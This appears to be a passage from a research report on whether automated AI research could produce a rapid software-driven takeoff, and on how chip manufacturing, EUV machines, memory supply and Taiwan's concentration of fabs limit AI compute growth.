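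Davidson would reject this correction because it holds the number of experiments fixed. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments at the same level of ability, so both inputs grow and the division by three no longer applies. His argument fails if experiments must grow with the largest training run to remain useful. Davidson doubts that they must, because over the past decade training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments fell, yet algorithms kept improving. But if Gundlach and his co-authors are right, some of that improvement depended on the growth of the training runs.

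### A thousand times the talent

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, estimated that the bottleneck would limit progress to 25 times its previous speed even if near-superintelligent AI made the pool of research talent 1,000 times larger, with every AI as productive as the best human researchers.

A 25-fold speedup from 1,000 times the labour implies almost no ceiling, although it looks like strong evidence for a compute bottleneck. With *a* = 0.5, it corresponds to a *ρ* of about −0.04, which puts the ceiling above a 30-million-fold speedup. The returns to extra researchers diminish steeply but never reach a practical limit. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* accordingly gave higher speeds for better AI, with 250 times for an AI vastly better than the best human researcher and 2,000 times for one much better than people at everything. These were unmeasured inputs to a scenario.

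In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced this forecast with its *AI Futures Model* (2025), in which faster coding helps less as the laboratory runs short of compute for experiments. The fastest takeoffs depend mainly on "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run and learning from the results. A researcher with better taste learns more from each experiment, so taste can partly replace chips. If taste improves faster than new ideas get harder to find, AI progress accelerates on the same chips. Otherwise the acceleration dies out and the laboratory has to wait for more compute.

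Simulations using settings chosen by Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors, give a 26% chance that AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence in under a year. He raised this to 30% after considering factors outside the model, including a shift towards research that needs less compute.

### Evidence from AI laboratories

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how well labour and compute substitute for each other in AI research. They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For each, they estimated the number of employees, their average wage, the rental price of compute and the amount of compute used for research.

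Their method relies on how firms respond to prices. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over this period. If one can easily replace the other, a company minimizing its costs should use far more compute per employee. The strength of this response gives the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, where *σ* = 1 ÷ (1 − *ρ*). The inputs are substitutes if *σ* is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

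In the simpler of the two models, which uses the total amount of research compute, *σ* is 2.58. The laboratories bought so much more compute per employee that labour's share of spending fell, as one would expect if compute could replace people. If this estimate is right, a shortage of compute would not stop a software explosion.

Their other model counts frontier experiments instead and gives the opposite result. The price of a unit of computing fell, but the largest training runs grew so quickly that the price of a full-size experiment rose faster than wages. In this model *σ* is −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean additional researchers are useless without additional experiments.

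We can't tell from the data which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one-third of training compute, the ratio The Information reported for OpenAI in 2024. That assumption keeps the number of frontier experiments constant across companies and years, even though the second model is meant for studying that number. Epoch AI estimated that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in the same year, which suggests a ratio of research to training compute of nine to one, though the two sources divide experiments from training differently.

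The result that favours an explosion is not robust either. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently, their estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which would make the inputs complements. This matters less in practice than it seems, because 0.89 corresponds to a *ρ* of −0.12 and, with *a* = 0.5, a ceiling of about 300 times the original speed.

The disagreement is about whether results from small experiments reliably hold for large models. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), the limited data suggest that a software explosion is impossible if experiments need proportionally more compute as frontier training runs grow, but it is unclear whether they do. Ho and Whitfill propose testing this directly. A laboratory could randomly assign compute budgets to researchers and count the useful innovations each group produces, or check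 how often improvements found in small training runs also work in large ones. Only a company with enough compute for a frontier training run could do the most informative version of these tests.

### How strong the software loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues ask how much each improvement in AI currently increases research effort, and whether that is enough for progress to accelerate without more compute or more people. This way, they don't need to choose a value of *ρ*. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score.

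On past trends, making software 2.7 times more efficient raises a model's score by about 6.5 points. For the loop to sustain itself, those 6.5 points must in turn multiply research effort by about 2.7, a gain of about 15% per point. The calculation assumes that software efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year, so that an increase in effort produces an equal proportional increase in efficiency.

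The productivity gain so far seems to be about 9% per point. Between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, the score of Anthropic's models rose 16 points. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them about four times as productive, and the 9% is that fourfold increase spread over 16 points, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. The engineers were also describing a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, and the gain applies to their own tasks, which are only part of research.

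The 15% threshold is also uncertain. Another estimate in the same paper is that software efficiency improves tenfold a year instead of threefold, which would lower the threshold to about 7% if everything else stayed the same. The 9% would already exceed that. Cunningham and colleagues conclude only that the loop is probably not yet self-sustaining but appears to be getting stronger. If compute becomes scarce relative to AI labour, the gain per point could fall again.

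They also describe an experiment in which the research organisation METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found some improvements cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors needed about $2,500 for each 1% of speedup, and their returns diminished much more slowly. The agents' result comes from a single run on a single task, but it is still a reason not to treat 160,000 AI workers as equivalent to the same number of good researchers.

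### When better software can replace chips

A laboratory with a tenth of its rival's chips but software ten times as efficient, for both training and running models, can train an equally good model and run as many copies of it. A software lead can therefore make up for fewer chips whenever the aim is to reach a known level of ability and use it widely. It can also do so in research if small experiments are reliable or good taste can replace many experiments.

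A capped speedup could still be valuable. At four times the normal speed, a laboratory makes two years of progress in six months, as long as ideas do not become much harder to find. That may put it far ahead of a rival that has more chips but no comparable AI researchers.

Chips become more valuable when AI makes research labour plentiful but experiments still need a lot of compute. In the formula with *a* = 0.5 and *ρ* = −0.2, doubling either input at the start raises research output by 40%. After labour has grown 1,000-fold, doubling it again adds only 14%, while doubling compute adds 73%. Near the ceiling, output is almost proportional to compute. The leader therefore gains more from each additional chip than a laboratory without AI researchers would, which gives it a strong reason to buy or borrow every chip it can.

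A software lead is also easier to lose. The AI Futures Project notes that companies learn one another's methods from published papers, from using rival models and from hiring away staff. If the rival in the example made its software equally efficient, it would immediately have ten times the smaller laboratory's effective computing power. The smaller laboratory therefore has to keep its methods secret or use its lead to obtain more chips before the rival catches up.

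## How AI chips are made and what limits their output

A laboratory that wants more AI chips depends on a chain of suppliers, and the slowest one limits how many it can get. Each chip consists of one or more processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, packaged with stacks of memory. Different companies make the processors and the memory, and a shortage of either delays the finished chip.

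| Step | Main companies | Typical time | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, Google with Broadcom, AMD, Amazon | 2–3 years | Most new designs need the same TSMC process |
| Wafer processing | TSMC | 3–4 months | Demand exceeds capacity |
| EUV lithography, within wafer processing | ASML (machines) | Under a minute per exposure, many exposures per wafer | Machine orders extend into 2028 |
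| Testing | TSMC and specialist firms | Days | No prominent shortage |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | 4–6 months, alongside the processors | Severe shortage |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, ASE, Amkor, Intel | 1–2 months | Tight but easing |
| Server assembly | Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron | Weeks | Depends on scarce parts, above all memory |

The times are rough industry norms, because the companies publish few exact figures. It takes about half a year to turn a wafer entering the factory into part of a finished server, and installing the server takes further weeks or months. In a six-month takeoff, nearly every chip that reached a data centre would come from a wafer already in production when the takeoff began.

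### From design to server

Engineers design a chip on computers, where they lay out tens of billions of transistors and simulate the result. They then order a set of masks, the plates that carry the pattern for each layer. Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) report in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* that all the main families of AI chips are moving to TSMC's 3-nanometre process, N3, in 2026. Nvidia's Rubin, Google's recent TPUs, Amazon's Trainium3, and the central processors and much of the networking silicon in Nvidia's new servers all use it. N3 and the newer N2 are TSMC's leading-edge nodes, its most advanced generations in volume production, though the numbers in their names no longer correspond to the size of any part of the chip.

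A chip factory starts with a wafer, a polished disc of silicon 300 millimetres across. Machines deposit a thin film, coat it with a light-sensitive layer, project a pattern onto it and etch away whatever the pattern leaves uncovered. They repeat this for dozens of layers, with cleaning and measurement in between, so one wafer goes through more than a thousand steps. This happens in a cleanroom because a speck of dust can ruin a chip. TSMC makes roughly 90% of the world's most advanced chips, according to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS.

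TSMC's inventory is roughly consistent with a processing time of three months. The company held 82 days of inventory in the third quarter of 2026, according to the investor call transcript in *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), though that figure also includes raw materials and finished wafers.

The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML sells machines that print with it. A gigawatt of Rubin chips requires about 55,000 N3 wafers, 6,000 5-nanometre wafers, 170,000 memory wafers and 2 million EUV exposures, according to Kandek's (2026) notes on an interview with Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis. The exposures would keep about 3.5 machines busy for a year.

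That works out to 65 exposures per machine per hour. ASML's current model can process 230 wafers an hour, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026), but older machines are slower, fine patterns need more light, and every machine stops for maintenance.

About 300 EUV machines are in use worldwide. If all of them worked only on AI hardware, they could make enough chips for about 85 gigawatts of new capacity a year. Patel, in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, expects the United States to add roughly 20 gigawatts in 2026, which would need about 70 machines if it all used Rubin chips. The machines already in use could therefore support far more AI production than they do now, but fewer chips would be made for phones, PCs and other products. Patel expects ASML's output of EUV machines to become the main constraint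 only by 2030.

Once a wafer is finished, machines test each die with fine probes to avoid spending money on packaging faulty ones. The chips are tested again after packaging. CNAS does not list testing among the shortages it describes.

The processors also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), or they would spend much of their time waiting for data. HBM makers stack dies of DRAM, the standard working memory in computers, and connect them vertically. Chiam and colleagues estimate that HBM uses about three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary DRAM, and nearly four times as much in the newest version, HBM4. Newer AI chips also carry more HBM. Rubin has 50% more than the first Blackwell chips, and its successor, Rubin Ultra, will have about four times as much as Rubin. This helps explain why a gigawatt of Rubin chips takes three times as many memory wafers as N3 wafers.

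In advanced packaging, machines mount the processor dies and memory stacks side by side on a base with very dense wiring. TSMC's version, CoWoS, was the tightest limit on AI chips in 2023. By March 2026, Chiam and colleagues described it as "tight but easing", because TSMC had expanded it and could send extra work to firms such as ASE and Amkor. But packaging can still hold up individual buyers. CNAS reports that a CoWoS shortage led analysts to cut their forecast of Google's 2026 output from 4 million chips to 3 million. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reports that TSMC promised in October to provide enough CoWoS capacity for its customers. TSMC has little reason to build more packaging lines than its wafers can fill.

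Server makers then combine the chips with central processors, ordinary memory, network links and cooling. They can expand production more easily than a chipmaker can expand a fab, but one missing part can delay a whole server. Each central processor in Nvidia's Rubin servers comes with three times as much ordinary memory as its predecessor. An analyst on TSMC's October call mentioned tight supplies of lasers for network links.

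### From wafers to H100-equivalents

How many dies fit on a wafer depends on their area. With a wafer diameter *d* and a die area *S*, a standard approximation is:

*dies per wafer = πd² ÷ 4S − πd ÷ √(2S)*

The first term divides the wafer's area by the area of a die, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies at the edge. An H100's processor die measures 814 square millimetres, so a 300-millimetre wafer holds about 63 complete dies.

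Some of those dies contain faults. If faults occur at random, with an average of *D* per square centimetre, the share of dies without any fault is *e*<sup>−*SD*</sup>, with *S* now in square centimetres. At 0.1 faults per square centimetre, 90% of small phone chips of 100 square millimetres would have no faults, but only 44% of dies as large as an H100's. Designers make many of the faulty dies usable by including spare processing cores and switching off faulty ones. TSMC does not publish its yields, so the example below assumes that 65% of the dies are usable.

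| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Wafers per month | 10,000 |
| Whole dies per wafer, at 814 mm² each | 63 |
| Usable dies per wafer, at 65% yield | 41 |
| Blackwell chips per wafer, at two dies per chip | 20.5 |
| Chips per wafer after a 5% loss in packaging (assumed) | 19.5 |
| Computing power per chip | 2.53 H100e |
| Computing power per wafer | 49 H100e |
| Computing power per year | 5.9 million H100e |

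At this rate, the 4 million H100e that all makers sold in the last quarter of 2025 would have taken about 27,000 wafers a month if they had all been Blackwell chips.

The example counts only the processor dies, so it understates how many wafers a working system needs. Chiam and colleagues calculate that about 109,000 N3 wafers would yield some 700,000 Rubin chips, or 6.4 per wafer, a third of the number in the table. Central processors and network chips could account for some of the difference, as could lower yields on the newer process, but the published figures don't establish the cause. Rubin is faster than Blackwell, however. At Dean's projection of about 6 H100e per Rubin chip, 10,000 N3 wafers a month would give 4.6 million H100e a year, so 5 million is a reasonable round figure for either generation.

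### Evidence of a shortage

CNAS argues that chip production replaced power as the tightest limit on AI computing in 2026, citing statements from company leaders. In January, TSMC's C. C. Wei said the bottleneck was his own company's wafers, not power. In February, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the bottleneck moves back and forth but was "again" chips. In March, OpenAI's chief operating officer said it was memory.

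These sources all have a stake in the issue. TSMC sells wafers, OpenAI wants its suppliers to expand, and CNAS uses the shortage to argue against selling AI chips to China. Companies also differ in what they lack. Microsoft was still naming energy as its main concern in late 2025.

TSMC's conduct is better evidence. Its N3 lines ran at about 70% of capacity in early 2025, but since late 2025 they have run near or above 100%, partly because TSMC has delayed maintenance. It also reportedly turned down requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more capacity. CNAS takes the figures on N3 use, and much of its other data on wafers and memory, from SemiAnalysis, so its report and the work of Patel and Chiam and colleagues do not independently confirm each other.

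Patel estimates that an H100 costs about $1.40 an hour to own and run over five years. Some laboratories have nevertheless signed two- or three-year rental contracts at up to $2.40 an hour. Patel argues that if Nvidia could make unlimited numbers of its newest chips, an H100 would be worth only about $1 an hour in 2026 and $0.70 in 2027, because newer chips do the same work more cheaply. The high rents show that working computers are scarce, but they also cover data-centre space and power, so they don't show which part is scarcest.

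Prices of some DRAM memory chips rose by more than 600% in 2025, according to CNAS. SK Hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, has said that the memory shortage could continue until 2030. A forecast that far ahead deserves some doubt, since memory makers have often built too much after a shortage. Repeated gluts helped reduce the industry from more than 20 significant producers in the 1990s to three main ones today.

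The same history explains why chipmakers were slow to expand. TSMC and the main memory companies invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, even though ChatGPT had already set off the rush for AI chips. Wei has said he is "very nervous" about whether the demand is real, and that careless expansion would be a disaster for TSMC.

TSMC is now spending much more. It plans to invest $60–64 billion in 2026 and had spent $40.6 billion of that by the end of September, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. That leaves $19–23 billion for the last quarter. Goldman Sachs expects it to invest $85 billion in 2027 and UBS $90 billion, 张 reports.

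The expected end of the shortage has nevertheless moved later. In April, Wei said supply would not meet demand until 2027. By October, ASML's largest customers expected demand for their chips to exceed supply through at least 2028, according to ASML's chief executive.

### Taking wafers from phones and PCs

The fastest way to make more AI chips is to shift production capacity from phone and PC chips. TSMC can give a production slot to another customer until the wafer enters production, and the first additional AI chips then appear after the usual months of processing and packaging. Nvidia made a similar shift within its own orders in March 2026, moving capacity from its older H200 to Rubin when H200 sales to China stalled.

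Chiam and colleagues estimate that phone makers will use 437,000 N3 wafers in 2026. A quarter of those wafers would yield about 700,000 Rubin chips or 1.5 million of Google's TPUv7. At 6 H100 equivalents (H100e) each, the Rubin chips would supply about 4.2 million H100e, slightly more than all AI chip makers sold in the last quarter of 2025. Moving 5% of the phone wafers to Rubin production would add about 100,000 chips.

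A buyer can use this reserve only once, and it is already shrinking. In Chiam and colleagues' model, AI accounts for just under 60% of N3 production in 2026, so giving AI every wafer would raise AI chip output by about 70%. They expect AI's share to reach 86% in 2027 without any emergency measures, and taking the remaining wafers would then add only 16%.

Memory production is harder to shift to AI. Chiam and colleagues calculate that cutting phone and PC shipments by a quarter would free DRAM equal to nearly 80% of this year's HBM demand, measured in bits. But HBM takes three to four times as many wafers per bit, so the freed production capacity would meet only about 20–27% of that demand. They also expect phone and PC shipments to fall by only 10–15%. And ordinary DRAM has become so expensive that its makers earn about as much from it as from HBM, so AI companies may have to pay more to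 persuade them to switch to HBM.

### Adding machines to existing buildings

Where a cleanroom has space, a chipmaker can add machines without waiting for a new building. Starting mass production still takes roughly most of a year, judging by TSMC's second fab in Arizona. By October 2026, the building was complete and TSMC was installing the machines, and it expected to begin mass production in the third quarter of 2027. Reaching full output takes longer, and this timeline assumes that the machines are available.

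TSMC has little empty cleanroom space for N3, and Chiam and colleagues expect this to keep its supply below demand for two years. TSMC is therefore converting 5-nanometre equipment and moving work between its 7-, 5- and 3-nanometre lines. An analyst quoted in *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production* (LaPedus, 2026) says it is also converting some 28-nanometre capacity in Taiwan. These changes take capacity away from older chips, some of which AI servers also need. TSMC plans to more than double its annual N2 capacity in 2027.

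The supply of EUV machines also limits how fast a fab can expand. ASML plans to increase production by 30% in 2027 and is studying another 30% increase for 2028 (ASML, 2026).

| Year | ASML's output of standard EUV machines |
|---|---|
| 2025 | 44 |
| 2026 | About 65 |
| 2027 | About 85 (planned) |
| 2028 | About 110 (if the second increase goes ahead) |

These are the current standard machines. ASML also makes small numbers of a newer type that prints finer patterns. At 3.5 machines per gigawatt, the 65 machines of 2026 could raise AI chip output by about 19 gigawatts a year if all of them were used for AI chips, but makers of phone chips and memory want them too. The analyst quoted by LaPedus estimates that TSMC could get 38 machines in 2027 but needs about 45. ASML said in October that its planned output for 2027 and 2028 would not fully meet demand.

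Upgrading machines already in use is quicker because it requires neither a new machine nor more floor space. ASML's customers are buying these upgrades eagerly. Tom's Hardware reports that a new model due in early 2027 will process up to 260 wafers an hour, 13% more than the current one. A fab gains the full benefit only if its other machines can keep up.

### Building new fabs

CNAS says building a fab takes two to four years, and sometimes longer, which agrees with Wei's estimate. According to a 2025 article that CNAS cites, building one in the United States takes twice as long and costs twice as much as in Taiwan.

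TSMC's own projects show a similar gap. The company announced the second of its new Tainan fabs only in October 2026, less than two years before mass production is due to start, so it had probably already prepared the site. It announced its second Arizona fab in December 2022, and mass production will begin there in 2027, nearly five years later. TSMC also plans an N3 fab in Japan for 2028.

TSMC plans to build 13 factories for advanced chips and packaging in Taiwan and five or six abroad over the next few years. CNAS reported in May that customers had already booked all the capacity of its planned fourth Arizona fab, though construction had not begun.

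During a fast takeoff, a project could benefit from fabs that TSMC had started years earlier, but only if it could outbid or displace the customers who had booked their capacity.

### The AI 2027 supply forecast

Dean's *Compute Forecast* projected in April 2025 that the world would have 100 million H100e by December 2027. Actual growth has so far been faster.

| End of year | Dean's forecast | Course since |
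|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 18 million | About 20 million sold |
| 2026 | 40 million | 50–60 million (projected) |
| 2027 | 100 million | 96–125 million (extrapolated) |

The 2026 projection uses Epoch AI's nine-month doubling time for the lower number and its expectation from May for the higher one. Both 2027 numbers start from 50 million. If makers kept delivering chips at their December 2026 rate, they would add about 46 million in 2027. If sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the total would reach 125 million, of which about 100 million would be running, given an average delay of three months. Dean's total therefore looks achievable even if growth slows sharply, as long as nothing major interrupts production.

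Dean was less accurate about what would limit production. He expected packaging and HBM to limit growth in the total area of AI chips to 1.65-fold a year, and better designs to raise computing power per unit of area 1.35-fold a year. He thought a wafer shortage was very unlikely before the end of 2027. AI chips had used at most 3% of TSMC's combined 5- and 3-nanometre capacity in 2023, and he calculated that they would need no more than about 40% of it by 2027.

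He was right about memory, but in 2026 wafers ran short and packaging eased. He missed this partly because he treated the two processes as a single pool of capacity. The main AI chip designers moved their accelerators to N3 at about the same time, along with the central processors and network chips that go with them, so N3 filled up much sooner than the combined capacity would have.

Dean also expected that wafer limits, once they arrived, would slow growth in chip area to about 25% a year. With designs still improving 35% a year, the computing power of new chips would grow about 70% a year and double every 16 months. ASML's planned increases of 30% a year point to a similar pace. Production has grown faster than that so far partly because chipmakers could shift wafers from other products to AI chips, but on N3 there may be few such wafers left to shift by the end of 2027.

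### Which delays AI could shorten

Very capable AI could help most where engineers lack knowledge or time. To raise yield, the share of dies that are usable, engineers search large amounts of measurement data for the causes of faults. If AI helped them raise yield from 65% to 85%, the same machines would produce 31% more usable chips. Even a perfect yield would add only 54%. Testing a change to the whole process also takes about three months, because wafers must go through the fab. In half a year, engineers could run many such tests in parallel but only two in sequence. Tests of a few steps at a time would be quicker.

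Companies have begun to use AI to schedule production and find faults in machines. According to ASML's *Annual Report 2025*, AI helps the company put its production steps in the best order, and its engineers use it to diagnose customers' machines and prevent breakdowns. ASML has also formed a partnership with the French AI developer Mistral AI to make its machines more productive and improve customers' yields, according to TipRanks' *ASML reports Q3 EPS EUR 5.49 vs EUR 5.28 last year*. Those are ASML's aims for the partnership and don't show how much AI has helped.

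Wafers spend months in the fab, partly waiting for machines, so better scheduling could shorten their stay. In a simple model with one machine and random arrivals, the average wait equals the processing time multiplied by *u* ÷ (1 − *u*), where *u* is the share of time the machine is busy. The average wait is 2.3 times the processing time when the machine is busy 70% of the time, and 19 times when it is busy 95% of the time. Real fabs control arrivals and do much better, but their queues also grow as they fill up. Managers can already rush a few urgent wafers through by delaying others. AI could reduce waiting more generally, which would bring deliveries forward, but the fab would still produce the same number of wafers a month unless its most heavily used machines also worked faster.

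AI could greatly shorten design work. It might design chips that get more computing out of each wafer or need less HBM, or adapt existing designs to other companies' factories. Intel and Samsung both had 2-nanometre products on the market in the first quarter of 2026, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026), and Samsung has won orders for some of Tesla's AI chips. Moving a design between manufacturers normally takes a lot of engineering because each process has its own rules and components. AI could do much of that work quickly, but a factory would still have to make new masks and process the wafers, and an untested design might need a second attempt.

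Films still take time to grow, and each layer has to wait for the one beneath it. AI might find faster recipes, but engineers would have to prove them on real wafers. ASML also depends on suppliers for precise mirrors, lasers and thousands of other parts. It told investors in July that its planned expansion needs no new cleanrooms of its own (StatementDog, *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, 2026), so extra floor space alone would not let it build machines much faster. AI could improve construction plans and catch mistakes, but people would still have to pour the concrete and install the pipes and machines unless many capable robots were available.

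Suppose AI raised yield to 85% and got 10% more working time out of existing machines within a year. Nobody has measured whether it could. Those gains would increase output 1.4-fold. If production would otherwise have grown 1.7-fold, it would instead grow 2.4-fold, close to the 2.5-fold growth of recent years. For about a year, that could replace the extra wafers that had come from phone production. After that, growth would again depend on new machines and buildings.

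## Dependence on chip factories in Taiwan

Most of the factories that make AI chips are in Taiwan, about 160 kilometres from China, which claims the island as its territory. A war, a blockade or a strong earthquake could cut off the chip supply of nearly every AI company at once. How much they would lose depends on Taiwan's share of production, for which published figures range from 46% to 92%.

### What the competing shares measure

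The 92% comes from *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Value Chain* (Varas and Varadarajan, 2021), a report by the Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which represents US chip companies. According to Tom's Hardware's *Industry study details semiconductor industry globalization problem*, the report put 92% of the world's manufacturing capacity below 10 nanometres in Taiwan and the other 8% in South Korea. The split appears to describe 2019, because the *2021 SIA State of the Industry Report* (2021) gives that year for the matching claim that no US factory made logic chips (processors, as opposed to memory) below 10 nanometres.

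In 2019 such chips went mostly into phones. Nvidia's best AI chip at the time, the V100, used a 12-nanometre process, so it was not one of them. Yet people still cite the number, and ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank, gave it as Taiwan's current share.

A later SIA report gives a very different split for 2022, with 69% in Taiwan and 31% in South Korea, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwanese research firm says TSMC will maintain foundry lead*. Samsung had opened large new lines in South Korea in the meantime, but a change this big in three years may also reflect different ways of counting.

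The research firm TrendForce counts foundry capacity, meaning capacity for making chips to other companies' designs. In a release that Business Wire carried in December 2023, it gave Taiwan 68% of the capacity at 16/14 nanometres and below, and nearly 80% of the capacity in the "EUV generations", which begin at about 7 nanometres. Taiwan's share of the wider group is lower because that group includes older processes that factories in the United States, China and South Korea also run. SIA's figures give Taiwan 40% of production between 10 and 22 nanometres. If Taiwan had 40% of the older capacity in TrendForce's wider group and 80% of the newer capacity, its overall share would be 68% if the newer capacity made up 70% of the group. That proportion is plausible, so the two TrendForce figures are compatible.

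| Measure | Year | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan's share of logic capacity below 10 nm (SIA) | 2019 | 92% |
| Taiwan's share of logic chips below 10 nm (SIA) | 2022 | 69% |
| Taiwan's share of foundry capacity in EUV generations (TrendForce) | 2023 | Nearly 80% |
| Taiwan's share of foundry capacity at 16/14 nm and below (TrendForce) | 2023 | 68% |
| Taiwan's share of all foundry capacity (TrendForce) | 2023 | 46% |
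| TSMC's share of foundry revenue | Early 2023 | 60% |

The 46% comes from van Gerven's *Taiwan continues to dominate the leading edge*, and the revenue share comes from SemiWiki's *Advanced Semiconductor Market Share by Country*. Revenue depends on price as well as quantity, and a wafer of 3-nanometre chips sells for several times as much as one made with an old process. TSMC's revenue also includes sales from its factories in China, Japan and the United States, while Taiwan's output includes chips from smaller firms such as UMC. *Taiwan at the Core* (2026), a book on a Taiwanese government website, puts Taiwan's share of the foundry market at over 78%. Foundry figures exclude the chips that Intel makes for itself.

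Published shares of chip production rarely single out AI chips, so Taiwan's share of them can only be roughly estimated. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The estimate here assumes that Huawei, smaller Chinese makers and Samsung together account for 5% of the world's new AI computing power, and TSMC for the rest. It also assumes that TSMC's Arizona site uses 5,000 wafers a month for Nvidia's Blackwell chips. At 49 H100e per wafer, the site would supply about 3 million H100e a year, or 7–10% of what the world will probably add in 2026. Taiwan's share would then be 85–88%, and somewhat higher if Arizona makes fewer AI chips, so about 90% is a fair estimate for the processors. For packaged chips the share is probably closer to 95%, because wafers from Arizona go to Taiwan for packaging.

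### Why production gathered there

Until the 1980s, most chip companies made the chips they designed. TSMC, founded in 1987, made only other companies' designs, and UMC later adopted the same model (TrendForce). A designer could hire TSMC without handing its plans to a competitor, and more companies could afford to design a chip than to build a factory. *The Global Microchip Conflict* (Harit and Budania, 2026) uses the widening gap between the cost of designing a chip and the cost of manufacturing one to explain how contract manufacturing made Taiwan the centre of the industry.

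A chip factory also has to stay busy to recover its cost. Suppose a factory costs $20 billion, can process 20,000 wafers a month and must recover that cost in five years. The building and machines then cost about $17,000 per wafer at full capacity and $33,000 at half capacity. A foundry with many customers can fill its lines more easily than a company with one product, and the revenue from full lines helps pay for the next generation. TrendForce also credits Taiwan's government support, skilled workers and reliable utilities. By 2023, only TSMC, Samsung and Intel could make logic chips below 10 nanometres at commercial scale, according to the Hoover Institution's *Silicon Triangle* (2023). UMC and the American company GlobalFoundries had chosen not to compete at that level.

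### What has moved to the United States

TSMC's site in Phoenix, Arizona, is the most important step away from dependence on Taiwan so far. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* counted six planned fabs there in early 2026, of which one was running, reportedly with high yields. That fab uses TSMC's 4-nanometre process, an improved version of its 5-nanometre one, and Nvidia showed the first Blackwell wafer from it in October 2025. The site cannot make Nvidia's Rubin chips until its second fab starts mass production in 2027.

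When TSMC announced the site in 2020, it planned to process 20,000 wafers a month there. At that rate, the first fab would supply almost 12 million H100e a year if it made only Blackwell chips, about a third of what the world will probably add in 2026. Its actual contribution is much smaller because it also serves other customers, including Apple. Still, it is the largest reserve of suitable capacity outside Taiwan that uses TSMC's own processes.

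The Arizona site still depends on Taiwan because US-made chips go there for packaging, according to The Straits Times' *The chips chokehold that could end the AI investment boom*. Amkor, an American packaging company, is building a plant near Phoenix and expects to start production there in early 2028. If the Arizona site lost access to Taiwan before then, it would need spare packaging lines in South Korea or at Intel.

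The US government has pushed TSMC to go further, moving from subsidies to tariffs and direct demands on executives, as Jacobs describes in *Washington tells Silicon Valley the Taiwan chip risk is no longer theoretical*. Under that pressure, TSMC agreed to add four plants by 2028 to the three it had already committed to, and to buy land for at least five more. This count differs from Stimson's because TSMC has changed its plans several times.

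In January 2026 the United States and Taiwan reached a trade deal that cut US tariffs on Taiwanese goods from 20% to 15%, according to The Independent's *Taiwan's AI-powered economy soars in the shadow of bubble fears*. In return, Taiwanese companies were to invest at least $250 billion in the United States, and Taiwan's government was to guarantee another $250 billion in credit. The deal also gives TSMC a reason to start building US fabs, because a Taiwanese company can import 2.5 times a fab's planned capacity free of the special duties on semiconductors while it builds that fab.

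Samsung and Intel are the only candidates to replace TSMC. Samsung is spending about $45 billion on two factories in Taylor, Texas, where Tesla is its first major customer. Intel is expanding in Arizona and may build a $100 billion campus in Ohio. Nvidia agreed to invest $5 billion in Intel and work with it on AI chips. Neither firm can yet replace TSMC in an emergency, and The Straits Times reports that Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom have no alternative at the scale they need.

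Forecasts of the shift again depend on which chips are counted. TrendForce's *Foundry Capacity Market Share of Advanced Process to Decline in Taiwan, Korea* (2024) projected that Taiwan's share at 16/14 nanometres and below would fall from 66% in 2024 to 55% in 2027, five points lower than TrendForce had forecast a few months earlier. For chips below 10 nanometres, SIA and the Boston Consulting Group expected the United States to have 28% and mainland China 2% by 2032, according to Le in the *South China Morning Post*. Jacobs gives the United States only about 10% of world output by 2030, but that figure includes older chips used in cars and appliances. Even at 28%, most advanced production would still be outside the United States.

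American fabs also need imports. According to *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026), more than 5% of the equipment and materials that US chipmakers buy come from China, which also has about 90% of the rare earths that chipmaking requires. China could therefore restrict some supplies to a factory in Arizona, even though a blockade of Taiwan would not reach it.

### A twelve-month halt

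By the start of 2027, manufacturers will have sold about 50 million H100e. With annual sales growing 2.5-fold each year, the stock would normally reach 125 million by the end of 2027. If Taiwan's output stopped for that whole year and no new chips arrived from anywhere else, the stock would stay at 50 million, or 40% of its expected size.

Some chips would come from elsewhere. Let *f* be the share of the expected new computing power that factories outside Taiwan could still deliver, and *g* the yearly growth factor:

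*stock after a year ÷ expected stock = [1 + f(g − 1)] ÷ g*

| Expected output that survives (*f*) | Stock after twelve months | Share of expected stock |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 million H100e | 40% |
| 5% | 54 million | 43% |
| 10% | 58 million | 46% |
| 20% | 65 million | 52% |

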